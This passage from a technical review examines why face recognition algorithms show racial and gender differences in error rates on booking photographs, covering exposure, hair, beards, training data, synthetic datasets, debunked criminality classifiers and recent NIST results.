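The same data suggest that exposing every photograph well would hardly change the racial gap in FMR at this threshold. Averaged over all the combinations of brightness that Wu and colleagues list, there are about 10 false matches per 100,000 comparisons for white men, 36 for African American men and 327 for African American women. These averages are almost the same as the rates for well-exposed pairs alone, because pairs in which both photographs are badly exposed raise the average about as much as pairs with mismatched exposure lower it. The main benefit of better exposure would be fewer missed matches.

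Wu and colleagues advise adjusting the lights for each person to reach an average skin brightness between 160 and 205. In MORPH, 62% of the photographs of white men and 59% of those of white women fall in this range, compared with 28% for African American women and 24% for African American men. Genuine and impostor scores were slightly better separated for pairs within a band covering most of this range than for well-exposed pairs in general. The separation, measured by d-prime, rose from 8.9 to 9.2 for white men and from 8.2 to 8.4 for African American women. These gains are small and similar in size, so they would do little to close the gap between the groups. Making very dark skin this bright could also conflict with passport-photograph standards, which require natural skin tones.

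Lighting has a clearer effect on same-person scores. Among women, Pangelinan and colleagues found in 2025 that the racial gap shrank steadily as they chose pairs of photographs closer in brightness. The gap was 24% smaller when the two photographs differed by no more than 10 levels of brightness, 30% smaller at 5 levels, and 47% smaller when their brightness was almost equal. This trend makes it more likely that lighting causes part of the gap. But the study used only one algorithm and no impostor pairs, so it provides no evidence about false matches.

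### Hair, makeup and the visible face

With ArcFace, women in MORPH have more false matches and more missed matches than men. In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) found that the difference remained when they used only images with neutral expressions, only images with faces level with the camera, or only images with foreheads free of hair and hats.

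Hair can also cover the ears and the sides of the face. In their 2021 study, Albiero and colleagues used software to label every pixel of the cropped photographs as face or something else. The face took up 25% to 45% of the image for most women in MORPH and 45% to 70% for most men.

The researchers then made the visible area of the face about equal for women and men. In every photograph, they blacked out the parts of the image where fewer than 10% of women had any visible face. For each photograph of a woman, they picked the photograph of a man whose visible face overlapped most with hers. This left 4,730 photographs of each sex for white people and 12,383 of each sex for African Americans.

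Women's FNMR was now the same as men's or slightly lower, but their FMR was still higher. Women's FNMR fell further in a white subset, with 2,702 photographs of each sex, that was also matched on makeup as detected by Microsoft software. Most of the extra missed matches among women in MORPH therefore seem to come from hair and makeup, which can change completely between two arrests.

False matches are harder to explain. Albiero and colleagues took one photograph per person and repeatedly merged the most similar templates into clusters. Women's templates merged at shorter distances than men's. The researchers concluded that women's faces are inherently more alike and speculated that face shape is the reason. *Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (2020), an earlier paper by Albiero and Bowyer, also attributes the difference to a narrower range of face sizes and shapes among women.

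The clustering is weak evidence that women's faces are more alike in reality, because the templates come from the algorithm itself. It shows only that the network places women's templates closer together, which the higher FMR had already shown. On web photographs of Asian celebrities, a network trained on equal numbers of women and men gave women slightly fewer false matches than men, and it placed men's templates slightly closer together.

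Pangelinan and colleagues tested face shape more directly. They describe measurements from 1,618 three-dimensional images of 583 women and 480 men; these images were not booking photographs. Men's faces averaged 122 mm from the bridge of the nose to the chin, compared with 112 mm for women, and varied more in length. The researchers compared wide faces with narrow ones. They also removed the longest and shortest male faces until both sexes varied about equally, and matched 464 photographs of each sex on the ratio of width to height. None of these steps noticeably changed the accuracy gap between women and men.

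That doesn't rule out an effect from the shape of the nose, jaw or eye sockets. Software rescales every face before comparing it, so the network gets almost no information about absolute width anyway.

### Beards and the gap between women and men

Women may also have more false matches because some men have beards, and two men usually look less alike if only one has a beard. Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, removed photographs of bald or bearded people from MORPH. They then selected women and men whose hair covered similar parts of the image.

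The table uses d-prime again, this time to measure the distance between women's and men's average scores in standard deviations.

| Group and network | Impostor scores, before | Impostor scores, after | Genuine scores, before | Genuine scores, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American, ArcFace | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| African American, gender-balanced network | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
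| White, ArcFace | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| White, gender-balanced network | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

The gap in impostor scores shrinks in every row, unlike when Albiero and colleagues equalised the visible face but kept the bearded men. If this result holds, the gap arises partly because beards make men's faces vary more, rather than because women's faces are naturally alike.

The evidence is much stronger for African Americans than for white people. With ArcFace, random subsets of the same size had an average impostor gap of 0.50 for African Americans (standard deviation 0.02), so a fall to 0.13 is very unlikely to be chance. For white people the average was 0.235 (standard deviation 0.03), and the matched value of 0.185 is less than two standard deviations below it. Only 684 photographs of each sex were left in the white sample, and very few pairs showed the same person.

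Bhatta and colleagues treat the 75% fall in d-prime for African Americans as a 75% fall in the false match rate gap, but d-prime does not predict false matches well. The 684 photographs form about 234,000 pairs. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, only about 23 of those pairs would match falsely, which is too few to measure a gap well.

The beard classifier also made many mistakes. It recognised 81 of 100 clean-shaven white men as clean-shaven, but only 32 of 100 clean-shaven African American men. Shadows and uneven skin colour were enough to cause errors. The African American men it selected as clean-shaven probably were, but they may not be typical of clean-shaven African American men.

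### Beards and the gap between races

Facial hair also affects error rates among men. Ozturk, Bezold and colleagues (2023), in *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias*, trained a network to mark the pixels that show facial hair, then sorted pairs of men in MORPH by how much each man had. They set a separate threshold for each race, aiming for 10 false matches per 100,000 comparisons. The table gives the rates they measured with ArcFace, first with these thresholds and then with a threshold for each kind of pair.

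| Pair of different men | African American, one threshold | African American, adapted | White, one threshold | White, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean-shaven | 25.5 | 9.7 | 12.8 | 10.3 |
| One clean-shaven, one with a large beard | 3.3 | 10.4 | 3.9 | 10.1 |
| Both with very large beards | 36.1 | 9.6 | 100.1 | 12.1 |

When the same match threshold is used for every pair, two white men with very large beards are about 26 times as likely to match falsely as a clean-shaven white man and a bearded one. For African American men, the ratio is about 11. Missed matches are more likely when only one of the photographs shows a beard, because a man who shaves between two arrests gets a lower same-person score.

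Adapted thresholds nearly remove these differences. They depend on the photographs and don't require guessing anyone's race, which avoids one objection to separate thresholds for demographic groups. They produce about three times as many false matches between clean-shaven and bearded men, but would miss fewer of the men who have grown or shaved off a beard. The results for African American men with very large beards are unreliable because two of the five random splits of the data had no false matches.

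Which race appears to do better can depend on how many men in the test have beards. In a follow-up, *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024) used d-prime to measure how well several networks separated genuine from impostor pairs. With a network trained on about 500,000 web images, d-prime for clean-shaven pairs was 6.86 for white men and 6.20 for African American men. When both men in a pair had facial hair, it was 6.82 for white men and 7.10 for African American men.

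Of the MORPH photographs that Ozturk and colleagues could classify, 83% of those of African American men showed facial hair, compared with 60% of those of white men. If a tester paired these photographs at random within each group, both men would have facial hair in about 69% of the African American pairs but only 36% of the white pairs. A comparison of the races in MORPH therefore partly reflects this difference in facial hair.

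But beards do not account for the whole racial gap in false matches. When Ozturk and colleagues (2023) compared pairs of clean-shaven men across races at the same threshold, African American men still had a higher FMR.

The effect may also differ in groups that MORPH barely covers. *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023) compares four racial groups of men and reports different trends for each. Asian men were clean-shaven in over 75% of their photographs, so a rule based on beards would make little difference for most of them.

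### Harder test sets made from MORPH

Current algorithms make so few errors on ordinary booking photographs that small tests can hardly detect differences between groups. In *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) selected 6,000 random pairs from MORPH 5, split equally between African American and white women and men. Fifteen networks classified at least 99.7% of them correctly.

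The researchers then built two harder sets, Hadrian and Eclipse. Each also has 6,000 pairs, divided equally among the groups it covers. Hadrian tests the effect of facial hair. Its genuine pairs show the same man with and without a full beard, and its impostor pairs show two different men with full beards. Eclipse tests the effect of exposure. Its genuine pairs combine a dark and a bright photograph of the same person, and its impostor pairs combine equally dark or equally bright photographs of two different people. No image appears more than six times in either set, so a few odd photographs can't dominate the result.

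| Group | Hadrian (facial hair) | Eclipse (exposure) |
|---|---|---|
| African American men | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| White men | 86.3% | 93.5% |
| African American women | – | 73.3% |
| White women | – | 65.3% |

These are ArcFace's accuracy figures, and guessing would give 50%. They show that exposure and beards can make a good network fail even on sharp frontal photographs. Because the researchers deliberately chose difficult pairs, the figures don't measure how often this happens in practice.

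The ranking of the groups in Eclipse also partly reflects how the researchers built it. For each group, they chose the 1,000 hardest genuine pairs from the available candidates. Before the final filtering, there were 7,000 candidate pairs for white women and only 2,098 for African American women. The 1,000 hardest pairs from a larger pool will usually be harder, which could explain some of the white women's lower accuracy. Pool size is unlikely to explain the large gap between women and men, because white men had more candidate pairs than African American women and still had much higher accuracy.

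Hadrian and Eclipse are free for non-commercial use, with the permission of MORPH's owner. That makes them useful to research groups that can't obtain the full dataset.

### The limits of one dataset

Of the roughly 34 studies in Kotwal and Marcel's table of possible causes, 13 use MORPH. When several of these studies agree, they have often used the same photographs of the same people, so a peculiarity of the dataset could affect them all. Only two of MORPH's race labels have enough photographs, and they leave out Asians and American Indians. American Indians had the highest false match rates in NIST's tests.

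Tests on other photographs provide some support. Bhatta and colleagues repeated their test on 344 indoor photographs of each sex from their university. With ArcFace, the gap between women's and men's impostor scores fell by 73%. Kotwal and Marcel describe a 2025 study by Kurz and others on web photographs, in which the gender gap disappeared once women and men had the same facial attributes.

Web photographs can also give misleading results. *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics* (2021) reports error rates for many attributes, each with a control group. At an FMR of one in 1,000, faces without a beard had an FNMR of 38.0%, compared with 32.5% for the controls. But the beardless group includes nearly all the women, whose FNMR was 42.5%, so the difference doesn't show that shaving causes missed matches.

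Most of the experiments also used openly available networks trained on web images. Police forces generally buy commercial algorithms, whose developers rarely disclose their training data. The causes of errors may differ between the two.

### The case for training data

A competing explanation is that the networks were trained on too few African American faces, or too little variety among them, to learn to tell them apart. On this view, African American faces are no more alike than white ones.

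The MORPH studies' best evidence for this comes from the commercial algorithm that Wu and colleagues tested alongside ArcFace. These are its rates for well-exposed pairs, again with a threshold based on white men.

| Group | ArcFace, false matches per 100,000 comparisons | Commercial algorithm, false matches per 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| White women | 35.9 | 52.8 |
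| African American men | 37.4 | 3.4 |
| African American women | 327.3 | 26.3 |

The racial gap differed between the two algorithms, although both compared the same photographs. With ArcFace, African American men had about four times the FMR of white men, but with the commercial algorithm they had about a third of white men's rate. African American women also had a lower rate than white women with the commercial algorithm. If the skin, lighting or faces alone caused the racial gap, it should have been similar for both algorithms, so much of it must depend on how developers build or train an algorithm. Women had a higher FMR than men of the same race with both algorithms, which fits better with an explanation based on beards or face shape.

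This doesn't prove that training data is responsible. Wu and colleagues don't know what data the commercial algorithm was trained on, and it may also have a different design. Kotwal and Marcel cite work by Dooley and others in which the choice of network architecture changed the differences between groups.

Balancing the training data has had mixed results. In the comparison by Bhatta and colleagues, before any matching on hair, the network trained on equal numbers of women and men had a smaller gap than ArcFace between women's and men's impostor scores for African Americans, but a larger one for white people. Ozturk and colleagues trained networks on equal numbers of clean-shaven and bearded photographs, and the differences between kinds of pair remained. Kotwal and Marcel conclude that a severe imbalance in the training data contributes to unequal errors but is not the only cause, and that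 balancing does not fully correct them.

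## What models learn when booking photographs are used for training

An algorithm's errors can depend on who appears in its training photographs and how the photographs were taken. Booking photographs are unusual in both respects, but developers rarely say whether they train on them.

### Who trains on booking photographs

The best-documented cases of training on mugshots are academic. Klare and colleagues, whose team included an FBI scientist, trained an algorithm on mugshots from Pinellas County in 2012. Wang, Otto and Jain (2015) used 471,130 mugshots of 29,674 people from the same county in *Face Search at Scale*. At least one vendor has also used mugshots, for a product that Deb and colleagues tested.

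Other companies have tried to acquire mugshots, but this is weaker evidence of training because they may have wanted the photographs only for a search database. An employee of Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, told police in Green Bay, Wisconsin, that the company was seeking every US mugshot from the past 15 years, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI sought every US mugshot from past 15 years*. Clearview also spent nearly a million dollars on a bid for 390 million arrest photographs, according to court records described in 404 Media's *Clearview AI*. The purchase failed, and Biometric Update's *Clearview seeks refund for failed bulk purchase of SSNs, facial photos* says Clearview had wanted the photographs for its face database. These reports don't show that Clearview trained an algorithm on mugshots.

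A lawsuit against Vigilant, a Motorola brand, is similarly inconclusive. Likeness Data accuses Vigilant of breaching a licence for a set of booking photographs when it launched a search product for police. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges facial recognition contract breach, amid questions about litigant* reports doubts about whether the complaint is legitimate. Even if it is, Vigilant could have used the photographs in a search product without training a model on them.

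Outsiders don't know where the training images for most deployed systems came from. *SoK* (2021), a survey of tools for evading face recognition, cites a US government report that describes a mix of academic datasets, proprietary data and photographs scraped from social media. Google, Amazon, Tencent and others tested or trained their algorithms on MegaFace, a large academic dataset of web photographs, according to Biometric Update's *MegaFace facial recognition dataset origin raises privacy and liability concerns*.

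Open networks are better documented. A common training set for them is MS1MV3, which has about 5 million images of 91,000 people and is derived from a collection of celebrity photographs on the web. *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias* (Kolla and Savadamuthu, 2022) reports that the set is 76.3% Caucasian, 14.5% African, 6.6% Asian and 2.6% Indian.

Many of the racial gaps that researchers have measured on MORPH came from networks trained on web photographs, so training on mugshots can't have caused those gaps. It could still widen or narrow racial gaps in other algorithms.

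### How the training set shapes errors

During training, the last layer of a network holds one direction in template space for each person in the training set. For a photograph of person y, the network measures the angle θ between the photograph's template and every one of these directions. ArcFace's training method then calculates

p_y = e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) ÷ [e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + the sum of e^(s·cos θ_j) over everyone else]

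Here p_y is the probability given to the right person, s is a fixed scale, and m is an extra angle that makes the task harder, so that photographs of one person end up close together. Training minimises the loss, −log p_y, which pulls the template towards the right person's direction and pushes it away from the others. The push away from person j is proportional to p_j, the probability given to that person.

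In an invented example with s = 10 and m = 0, a template has a cosine of 0.7 with the right person, 0.5 with a lookalike and 0 with someone who looks different. Their probabilities are 88%, 12% and 0.08%, so the push away from the lookalike is almost 150 times as strong as the push away from the person who looks different. If the lookalike were not in the training set, the probability for the right person would be 99.9%, and the network would learn almost nothing more from this photograph.

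If a training set includes few people from a group, it contains few lookalikes from that group. The network can distinguish these people from everyone else largely by features the whole group shares, and it needs only a few more features to distinguish them from each other. When it later processes new people from that group, it may produce similar templates for them. Different people then get high similarity scores, which causes more false matches when the same threshold is used for all groups.

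As a group gets smaller, the number of pairs of different people in it falls faster than the number of people. If MS1MV3's percentages apply to people, the set has about 29 times as many Caucasian people as Indian people, but about 860 times as many pairs of different Caucasian people as pairs of different Indian people.

Kolla and Savadamuthu measured the average similarity between faces of different people in the same group. It was 0.002 for Caucasian faces, 0.024 for Asian faces, 0.025 for African faces and 0.061 for Indian faces. Average similarity was therefore lowest for Caucasian faces, the largest group in MS1MV3, and highest for Indian faces, the smallest. They don't say which network produced these figures, and averages are a weak guide to false matches.

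Adding a person to a training set gives the network another face to tell apart from the rest, while adding another photograph of someone already in the set mainly teaches it to ignore changes such as a new haircut or ten years of ageing. A set can be balanced by number of people but not by number of photographs, or the reverse. MORPH, for example, has nearly equal numbers of Black and white men but 59% more photographs of the Black men. Since each photograph normally counts equally in training, the Black men would have more influence on the network without adding more faces to tell apart.

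The size of a training set matters as well as its demographic balance. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) lists the size and diversity of the training data, the network's capacity and the training method among the factors that determine how well a network tells people apart. Training on all of NIST's main mugshot collection, for example, would expose a network to far more American Indian faces than training on a typical web dataset, even though American Indians are a tiny share of the collection.

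### Training on one kind of photograph

Training a network only on booking photographs does not require it to learn how a face looks different when the head turns sideways or half the face is in shadow.

Wang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of this problem. They compared their network with a commercial product that was among the best in a 2014 NIST test. They retrained their network on the Pinellas photographs for the mugshot test and used a version trained on 494,414 web images for the test on web photographs. The table shows the share of genuine pairs that matched at a false match rate of one in 1,000.

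| Test photographs | Commercial product | Wang and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|
| Pinellas mugshots | 99.3% | 97.7% |
| Web photographs | 58.6% | 83.4% |

The commercial product did better than the other algorithm on mugshots and much worse on web photographs. Wang and colleagues explain that most commercial products of the time had been trained on controlled images, such as mugshots or driving licence photographs. That is plausible, but they didn't have the vendor's training data, and the two algorithms also differed in design. A direct test would train the same network once on mugshots and once on web photographs, then run both versions on both kinds of image.

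### Training on one demographic group

Klare and colleagues came closer to a controlled experiment, because they changed only the people in the training set. Their algorithm predates modern neural networks. It measures the texture of small patches of the face, then uses training photographs to learn which combinations of these measurements best tell people apart. They trained one version each on Black, white and Hispanic people, and another on an equal mix. The all-Black and all-white training sets each had about 8,000 people, with two mugshots per person.

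This table gives the share of genuine pairs that matched at a false match rate of one in 1,000. The untrained version uses only the texture measurements.

| Training set | Black people | White people | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 70.5% | 5.2 |
| Equal mix | 78.4% | 83.0% | 4.6 |
| Black people only | 80.2% | 81.0% | 0.8 |
| White people only | 75.4% | 84.5% | 9.1 |

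Each group did best when the algorithm had trained only on that group. Equal training left most of the original gap, while training only on Black people nearly closed it, partly by lowering the result for white people. (The Hispanic results are hard to interpret. All three single-group versions matched only about 60% of Hispanic pairs, fewer than the untrained version did.)

Changing the training set improved accuracy much less for women. The version trained on equal numbers of women and men matched 73.0% of women's genuine pairs and 86.2% of men's. The version trained only on women matched slightly fewer of the women's pairs, 71.5%. Klare and colleagues concluded that women were inherently harder to recognise and suggested makeup as a reason, which fits the later findings on hair and makeup in MORPH.

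These comparisons use a separate threshold for each group, so they don't show how training affects false matches at a shared threshold. They may not apply to modern networks, which learn what to measure from the images instead of starting with fixed measurements.

Klare and colleagues proposed giving investigators several algorithms, each trained on a different demographic group, and letting them choose one based on the suspect's apparent race, sex and age. Kotwal and Marcel point out that collecting demographic labels costs money and may breach privacy or anti-discrimination law, while software that guesses the labels will make mistakes that affect the match.

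### Sixteen training mixes

Kolla and Savadamuthu ran a similar experiment with a modern network and ArcFace's training method. They used a web dataset with 7,000 people and about 300,000 photographs in each of four groups, which they call African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They trained one version of the network on each of the 15 possible combinations of these groups and another on MS1MV3. They tested all 16 versions on 6,000 genuine and 6,000 impostor pairs of web photographs from each group.

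The table shows the percentage of pairs classified correctly. The "group left out" column is for a network trained on the other three groups.

| Group tested | All four groups | Group left out | MS1MV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 94.9% | 83.1% | 96.8% |
| Asian | 94.4% | 85.6% | 96.4% |
| Caucasian | 97.0% | 92.1% | 99.0% |
| Indian | 95.5% | 92.1% | 97.3% |

Leaving a group out of the training set reduced accuracy for that group by 3 to 12 percentage points. Little of this drop came from the smaller training set. When the African photographs were left out, for instance, accuracy for the other three groups fell by only about one point.

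The harm is greater than these figures show, because Kolla and Savadamuthu chose the best threshold for each group separately. With separate thresholds, the network trained without African faces has an average accuracy of 91.7% across the four groups, but with a single threshold for all the test pairs, its accuracy is 86.6%. For the network trained on all four groups, the figures are 95.4% and 95.1%. Leaving out a group therefore shifts its scores as well as making its members harder to tell apart, and both effects lower accuracy in a system with one threshold.

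Even when trained on equal numbers of people and photographs from each group, the network had an error rate of 5.6% for Asian faces and 3.0% for Caucasian faces. With MS1MV3, a larger, unbalanced set, the rates were 3.6% and 1.0%. The balanced set roughly halved the ratio between the two error rates, from 3.7 to 1.9, but MS1MV3 produced fewer errors for every group.

Balancing the training set seems to have had more effect on false matches. Kolla and Savadamuthu also found the threshold that gives each group a false match rate of one in 1,000. With the balanced set, the four thresholds were similar. With MS1MV3, the threshold was less strict for Caucasian faces than for the other groups, so a shared threshold would give the other groups more false matches. However, false match rates are very sensitive to the threshold, so groups with similar thresholds could still have sizeably different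 false match rates at a shared one.

A group's share of the training set doesn't predict its accuracy well. Indian faces make up the smallest part of MS1MV3 but had the second-highest accuracy. Kolla and Savadamuthu suggest that networks can learn partly from groups with similar faces, and that photo quality also affects accuracy. The African training photographs had the best quality scores and the Asian ones the worst, though Kolla and Savadamuthu acknowledge that the scoring software may be biased.

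The test set also has few African women. The researchers estimate that women are only 1.6% of the African group, compared with 26% to 32% of the other groups. Face recognition usually makes more errors on women, so the accuracy figures for the African group are probably too high. Kolla and Savadamuthu also interpret some differences that are far too small to be meaningful, such as the one between accuracies of 92.93% and 92.97%. With 12,000 pairs, the sampling error alone is about 0.2 percentage points.

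### Where the developer is based

If training data matters, algorithms should do best on faces like those in the country where they were developed, because developers are likely to have more photographs of local people. Klare and colleagues describe this pattern in NIST's 2006 test, where East Asian algorithms did better than Western ones on Asian faces and worse on white faces.

In 2019, Grother and colleagues used portraits from immigration applications and found that most algorithms had high false match rates for people born in East Asia. But several algorithms developed in China had low rates for them, sometimes lower than for white people. This is evidence that the high rates are not an unavoidable result of East Asian faces being more alike.

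The pattern is weaker evidence about training data specifically. Grother and colleagues did not see the training sets, so they used the developer's location as a proxy for the race of the people in them. Chinese developers may also have chosen different network designs or paid more attention to errors on East Asian faces during testing. The pattern also does not hold for every algorithm from China.

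### Balanced and synthetic training sets

A deliberately unequal training set might reduce racial differences in error more than a balanced one. Kotwal and Marcel describe a 2021 study by Gwilliam and others in which sets skewed towards African faces did this. Klare and colleagues' version trained only on Black people also had the smallest gap.

The experiments suggest that training on mugshot collections, in which Black people are over-represented, would make an algorithm better at telling Black people apart, not worse as critics often assume. The groups at greater risk of poor accuracy would be those with few people in the collection, such as Asians in Pinellas County. But none of these experiments involved training a modern network on a real mix of mugshots and measuring false matches by race.

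Kotwal and Marcel warn that balancing a dataset by discarding photographs of the larger groups may lower overall accuracy. They also cite Wu and Bowyer, who argue that equal numbers of people and images are not enough if brightness and head angle still differ between groups.

With synthetic faces, developers can add people to a dataset instead of removing them, and avoid some of the objections about consent. The results so far are mixed. *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025) compared networks trained on several synthetic datasets with one trained on real photographs. The networks trained on synthetic data had a larger gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. Asian faces usually had the lowest accuracy.

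In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by controlling the race, sex and age of the people they generated. They trained a network on about 500,000 images of 10,000 synthetic people and compared it with networks trained on two other synthetic datasets, Vec2Face and HyperFace. They used one threshold for everybody, set for an overall false match rate of one in 1,000, and divided each racial group's rate of missed matches by the overall rate. A ratio of 1 means the group's rate equals the overall rate.

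Across five standard tests, the ratio for the worst-off group averaged 1.10 for SynthFaces, 1.28 for HyperFace and 1.53 for Vec2Face. On a separate test set with equal numbers from each group, SynthFaces' ratio was 1.01. However, Karpukhin and colleagues acknowledge that SynthFaces' overall accuracy was lower.

The lower accuracy makes the ratios harder to interpret. No group can miss more than 100% of its genuine pairs, so a network that misses 80% overall can't have a ratio above 1.25, while one that misses 5% could have a ratio as high as 20. A poor network can therefore look fair because it fails often for every group. The networks also differed in size and in the number of training images, so balance may not explain all of the improvement. The ratio also covers only missed matches, while the largest racial differences on booking photographs are in false matches.

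SynthFaces still depends on real photographs, because Karpukhin and colleagues trained the part of their system that creates synthetic people on about 50,000 templates from real faces. They warn that the image generators they used are biased too, so faces from rarer groups may be less varied or less realistic. Those groups would then have fewer useful lookalikes, even if every group had the same number of synthetic people.

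### Classifiers said to detect criminals

Training on booking photographs fails most clearly when a network learns to recognise the type of photograph instead of anything about the person. In 2020, Hashemi and Hall reported a neural network that supposedly separated criminals from non-criminals by their faces with 97% accuracy. Bowyer, King and colleagues explain in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (2020) how such a result can arise even when the faces do not differ.

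Hashemi and Hall used 5,000 NIST mugshots as their "criminal" images and 5,000 photographs from five other face datasets as their "non-criminal" ones. They cropped the faces, converted the second set to grey and resized everything to 128 by 128 pixels. This made the two sets look alike, but several differences remained:

- The mugshots were photographs of old prints, all digitised with the same model of camera. The others were direct photographs of people, taken with various cameras.
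- The mugshots had been grey from the start, while the researchers had converted the others from colour.
- The mugshot files used PNG, a format that preserves every pixel. The others used JPEG, which discards fine detail and leaves traces of compression.

Each of these differences matched the labels perfectly, so a network could classify every image correctly from any one of them. Men also made up 96% of the "criminals" but 75% of the "non-criminals", so labeling every man a criminal and every woman a non-criminal would have been right 61% of the time.

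Testing on images that the network did not see in training normally guards against misleading results. It doesn't help here because the test images came from the same sources and had the same differences. Hashemi and Hall mentioned that the two sets were collected under different conditions but considered the effect negligible in most cases.

Bowyer and colleagues showed that the task is easy. They took 1,721 mugshots from the same NIST dataset and 1,721 web photographs from another set, and used 60% of them to train a simple classifier based on the directions of edges in the image. It classified 95.9% of the remaining images correctly, close to Hashemi and Hall's result. When they ran it on 689 portraits from FERET, an older research dataset whose subjects had probably never been convicted of anything, it labelled 63% of them criminal.

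The FERET result shows that high accuracy on images from the original sources is no evidence that a classifier can detect criminals. It does not prove what Hashemi and Hall's network had learned, because it comes from a different classifier.

The labels were wrong as well. A mugshot shows that police arrested someone, not that the person committed a crime, and the researchers had no way to check that everyone in the other photographs was innocent. Bowyer and colleagues argue that no correct labels could exist. They imagine photographs of one man before he thinks of a crime, after he decides to commit it, after he does so, during his prison sentence and after his release. None of these events changes his face in a distinctive way, so any point for switching the label to "criminal" is arbitrary. Laws also differ, so the same person using marijuana may be a criminal in one state and not in another.

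An earlier study by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang used no mugshots but had a similar flaw. Its 730 "criminal" images were ordinary identity photographs from Chinese police sources, while its 1,126 "non-criminal" images came from the internet. Any consistent difference between the two sources could have produced the reported 89.5% accuracy.

The publisher retracted Hashemi and Hall's paper because the two researchers had not sought approval from their ethics committee, according to The Markup's *Special Database 18* (2023). The retraction therefore did not settle the scientific dispute, and similar work continued. *Pre-Trained Language Transformers are Universal Image Classifiers* (2022) describes a classifier trained on "noncriminal" face shots and on images of arrested or wanted people from nine sources. The researchers cropped each face to an oval to keep the background from influencing the result,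 but cropping does not remove differences in lighting, camera, compression or expression.

Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any study that claims to detect criminality from faces if its images with different labels come entirely from different sources. For researchers who still believe that criminality shows in the face, they suggest a fairer test using identical twins, only one of whom has a criminal record. Another option is to crop two similar-looking people, only one with a record, from the same group photograph, so that the camera, lighting and file format are the same for both faces.

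## Whether results on booking photographs hold for newer algorithms and other images

The main measurements of racial differences in error rates on booking photographs date from 2019, and the pictures police search with often look very different from booking photographs. Those error rates could be wrong for a system in use today because the algorithm is newer, the images are different, or the operator has kept a match threshold set on booking photographs.

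### Newer algorithms miss fewer people

In his 2026 talk, Grother plotted the missed matches of algorithms that Rank One Computing submitted to NIST between 2017 and 2026, with the threshold set for a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million. He described the gains as broad and durable. Some older software performed poorly. A 2014 algorithm from Cogent gave Grother's two photographs of John Lennon a score that 48% of pairs of different people would reach, which is about what two strangers would typically get.

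Searches of booking photographs have also become very accurate. The largest gallery in NIST's regular mugshot tests has one photograph of each of 12 million people (NIST, 2021). In February 2023, an algorithm from Idemia searched it with 99.88% accuracy, or about 12 errors in 10,000 searches, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including the one with 12 million people.

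Grother now expects a search to succeed essentially every time if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the enrolled photograph is not too old, and the image is free of manipulation and serious quality problems. He still lists twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks and demographic differences as caveats.

People enrolled in their early teens are another exception. Grother presented a test in which a February 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI searched a gallery of 1.6 million airport entry photographs, balanced by sex and age group. When the enrolled photographs were from people's early teens and the new ones were taken ten years later, the algorithm missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. At other ages, men were easier to recognise than women, as in most tests on booking photographs. Some other algorithms did much better on teenagers.

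These gains don't help a police force that still runs old software. Error rates from 2019 may still be roughly right for that force, though they may be out of date for one that has updated its algorithm. Grother calls the use of legacy algorithms a risk and recommends regular updates, with contracts that allow them.

### Why better accuracy need not mean smaller differences

NIST's accuracy rankings mostly reflect missed matches. The Bipartisan Policy Center explains that in April 2023, NIST measured these misses at a threshold that limited the false positive identification rate (FPIR) to 0.003, or 0.3% of searches for people not in the gallery. A better algorithm misses fewer people at that limit, but the limit applies to all searches together, so one group's false positive rate can be far above it.

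An algorithm could rank first in NIST's test with a false positive rate 50 times as high for a small group as for everyone else. If 1% of searches are for people from that group and 10% of those searches return a false positive, compared with 0.2% of other searches, the overall rate is still just under 0.3%. This is a realistic concern because American Indians had the highest false match rates on booking photographs in 2019 and are less than 1% of the people in NIST's main collection.

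IDEMIA Public Security's announcement is about accuracy, and first place in the mugshot searches is not evidence of equal false positive rates across demographic groups. Checking a vendor's claim of fairness requires NIST's demographic results for the same version of the algorithm.

Better accuracy can still reduce false matches for every group, even if the ratio between the groups stays the same. If an algorithm separates genuine and impostor pairs very well, its operator can raise the threshold to prevent more false matches while losing few correct ones.

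In 2019 Grother and colleagues acknowledged that developers in NIST's tests had a strong incentive to reduce missed matches overall. They planned to publish results that would also encourage developers to equalize false positive rates across demographic groups. NIST now publishes such results in its demographic tables.

### Current demographic differences

NIST's current tables do not use booking photographs. To measure false matches in verification, NIST compares good frontal portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. There are 50 such groups, made up of two sexes, five age groups and five regions. The table, last updated in March 2025, gives each algorithm's best and worst groups, the ratio between their false match rates, and the ratio of women's false match rate to men's.

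NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives some of the results for Innovatrics-011, a verification algorithm, at a single threshold.

| Group | FMR |
|---|---|
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 |
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 |

The rate for the older Nigerian women is about 220 times the rate for the young Polish men, but these groups differ in sex, age and country of birth. In results for men aged 20 to 35 only, also from Grother's 2026 slides, the same algorithm was about 15 times as likely to falsely match two Ghanaian men as two Polish men.

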